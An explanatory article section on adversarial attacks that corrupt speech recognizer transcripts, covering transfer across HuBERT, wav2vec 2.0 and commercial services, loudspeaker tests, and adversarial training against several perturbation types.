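### Other recognizers and real rooms

The audio computed on Whisper small also caused errors in recognizers with a different design, with a WER of 39.8% for a HuBERT model with CTC and 42.1% for a wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC. WER stayed above 30% for HuBERT with every defense in the study, and a low-pass filter raised it to 48.2% for wav2vec 2.0. The researchers attribute the transfer between models to the features, which describe speech sounds that all recognizers rely on, not details specific to one model. The attack's encoder, WavLM, may also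 have helped, since it is closely related to HuBERT and earlier work found that attacks transfer unusually well between self-supervised models.

In the loudspeaker test mentioned earlier, the researchers played the 100 utterances, which came from only three people, indoors at a fixed volume. WER was 7.5% for the original speech and 78.2% for the attacked speech, so the room and equipment caused few of the errors. The researchers call this result preliminary and do not say whether the recognizer had a defense.

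Jin and colleagues' attack also worked on commercial services from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba. Excluding recordings for which a service returned no text, at least half of the characters were wrong in 78% to 91% of cases. Smoothing the waveform or lowering its sampling rate hardly helped. Trying to remove the perturbation with an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the audio, left the speech unintelligible to people. Jin and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained recognizer.

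Both attacks are meant to corrupt the transcript, not to make the system output a chosen sentence. Jin and colleagues use a target phrase to guide their search, but the services don't reliably output it. Adversarial training might still stop attackers from using resynthesized speech to produce a chosen command, but neither study tests this. A voice assistant that misunderstands a request can ask the user to repeat it, but a transcription or monitoring service may store the wrong text without anyone noticing.

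### Training on several kinds of perturbation

The obvious response is to include resynthesized speech in adversarial training. Let L₁ be the loss on the worst waveform noise the program finds for a recording and L₂ the loss on the worst resynthesized version. The developer could then solve

minimize over θ: average of max( L₁, L₂ )

If L₁ is 2 and L₂ is 5, the program trains on the resynthesized version of that recording. If it used the average of L₁ and L₂, it would train on both versions. Either way, taking seven steps for each kind of perturbation requires 14 gradient computations before every update, so training takes about 15 times as long as normal instead of eight. Choosing one kind at random for each batch would avoid the extra computation, but the recognizer would train on each kind only half as often.

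No published speech recognizer seems to have been trained this way. Qi and colleagues perturbed a recognizer's internal phoneme representation during training, but they measured only its accuracy on difficult, non-adversarial speech. Other studies combine several ways of searching for perturbations within a single limit. Huq and colleagues' mixPGD, for example, improved on PGD training by combining two objectives, but it kept all the noise within one tiny L∞ limit.

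Pal and colleagues combined three objectives for speaker recognition: the usual classification loss, feature scattering, and a loss that pushes the most similar wrong speaker ahead of the right one. Under PGD-40, accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 75.6% for ordinary PGD training. Accuracy on clean speech was 97.7%, compared with 97.3% for PGD training and 99.6% for an undefended network. The gain over PGD training is modest, and the test attacks used the same L∞ limit as the training.

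Results from Nafez and colleagues suggest that training on a broader mixture of perturbations could raise WER on some inputs. They compared training only on noise computed on the public model with training that also included noise computed on the private model. Averaged over six combinations of recognizer and language, the broader training lowered WER under surrogate attacks from 56.7% to 45.2%, but raised it from 23.0% to 28.9% under attacks on the public model and from 15.2% to 16.5% on clean speech. The two kinds of noise differed only in the model used to compute them. Resynthesized speech differs much more from waveform noise, so training on both could worsen this tradeoff, or the two could have little effect on each other.

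Generating the feature attack took about ten seconds per recording on a data-center GPU. At that speed, one GPU would need about 33 days to attack all 281,241 utterances in LibriSpeech's training set once. Because the attack uses a public recognizer, a developer could store the results and reuse them in every training pass. The recognizer being trained might then learn to resist only that encoder and vocoder, so a fair test would use different ones.
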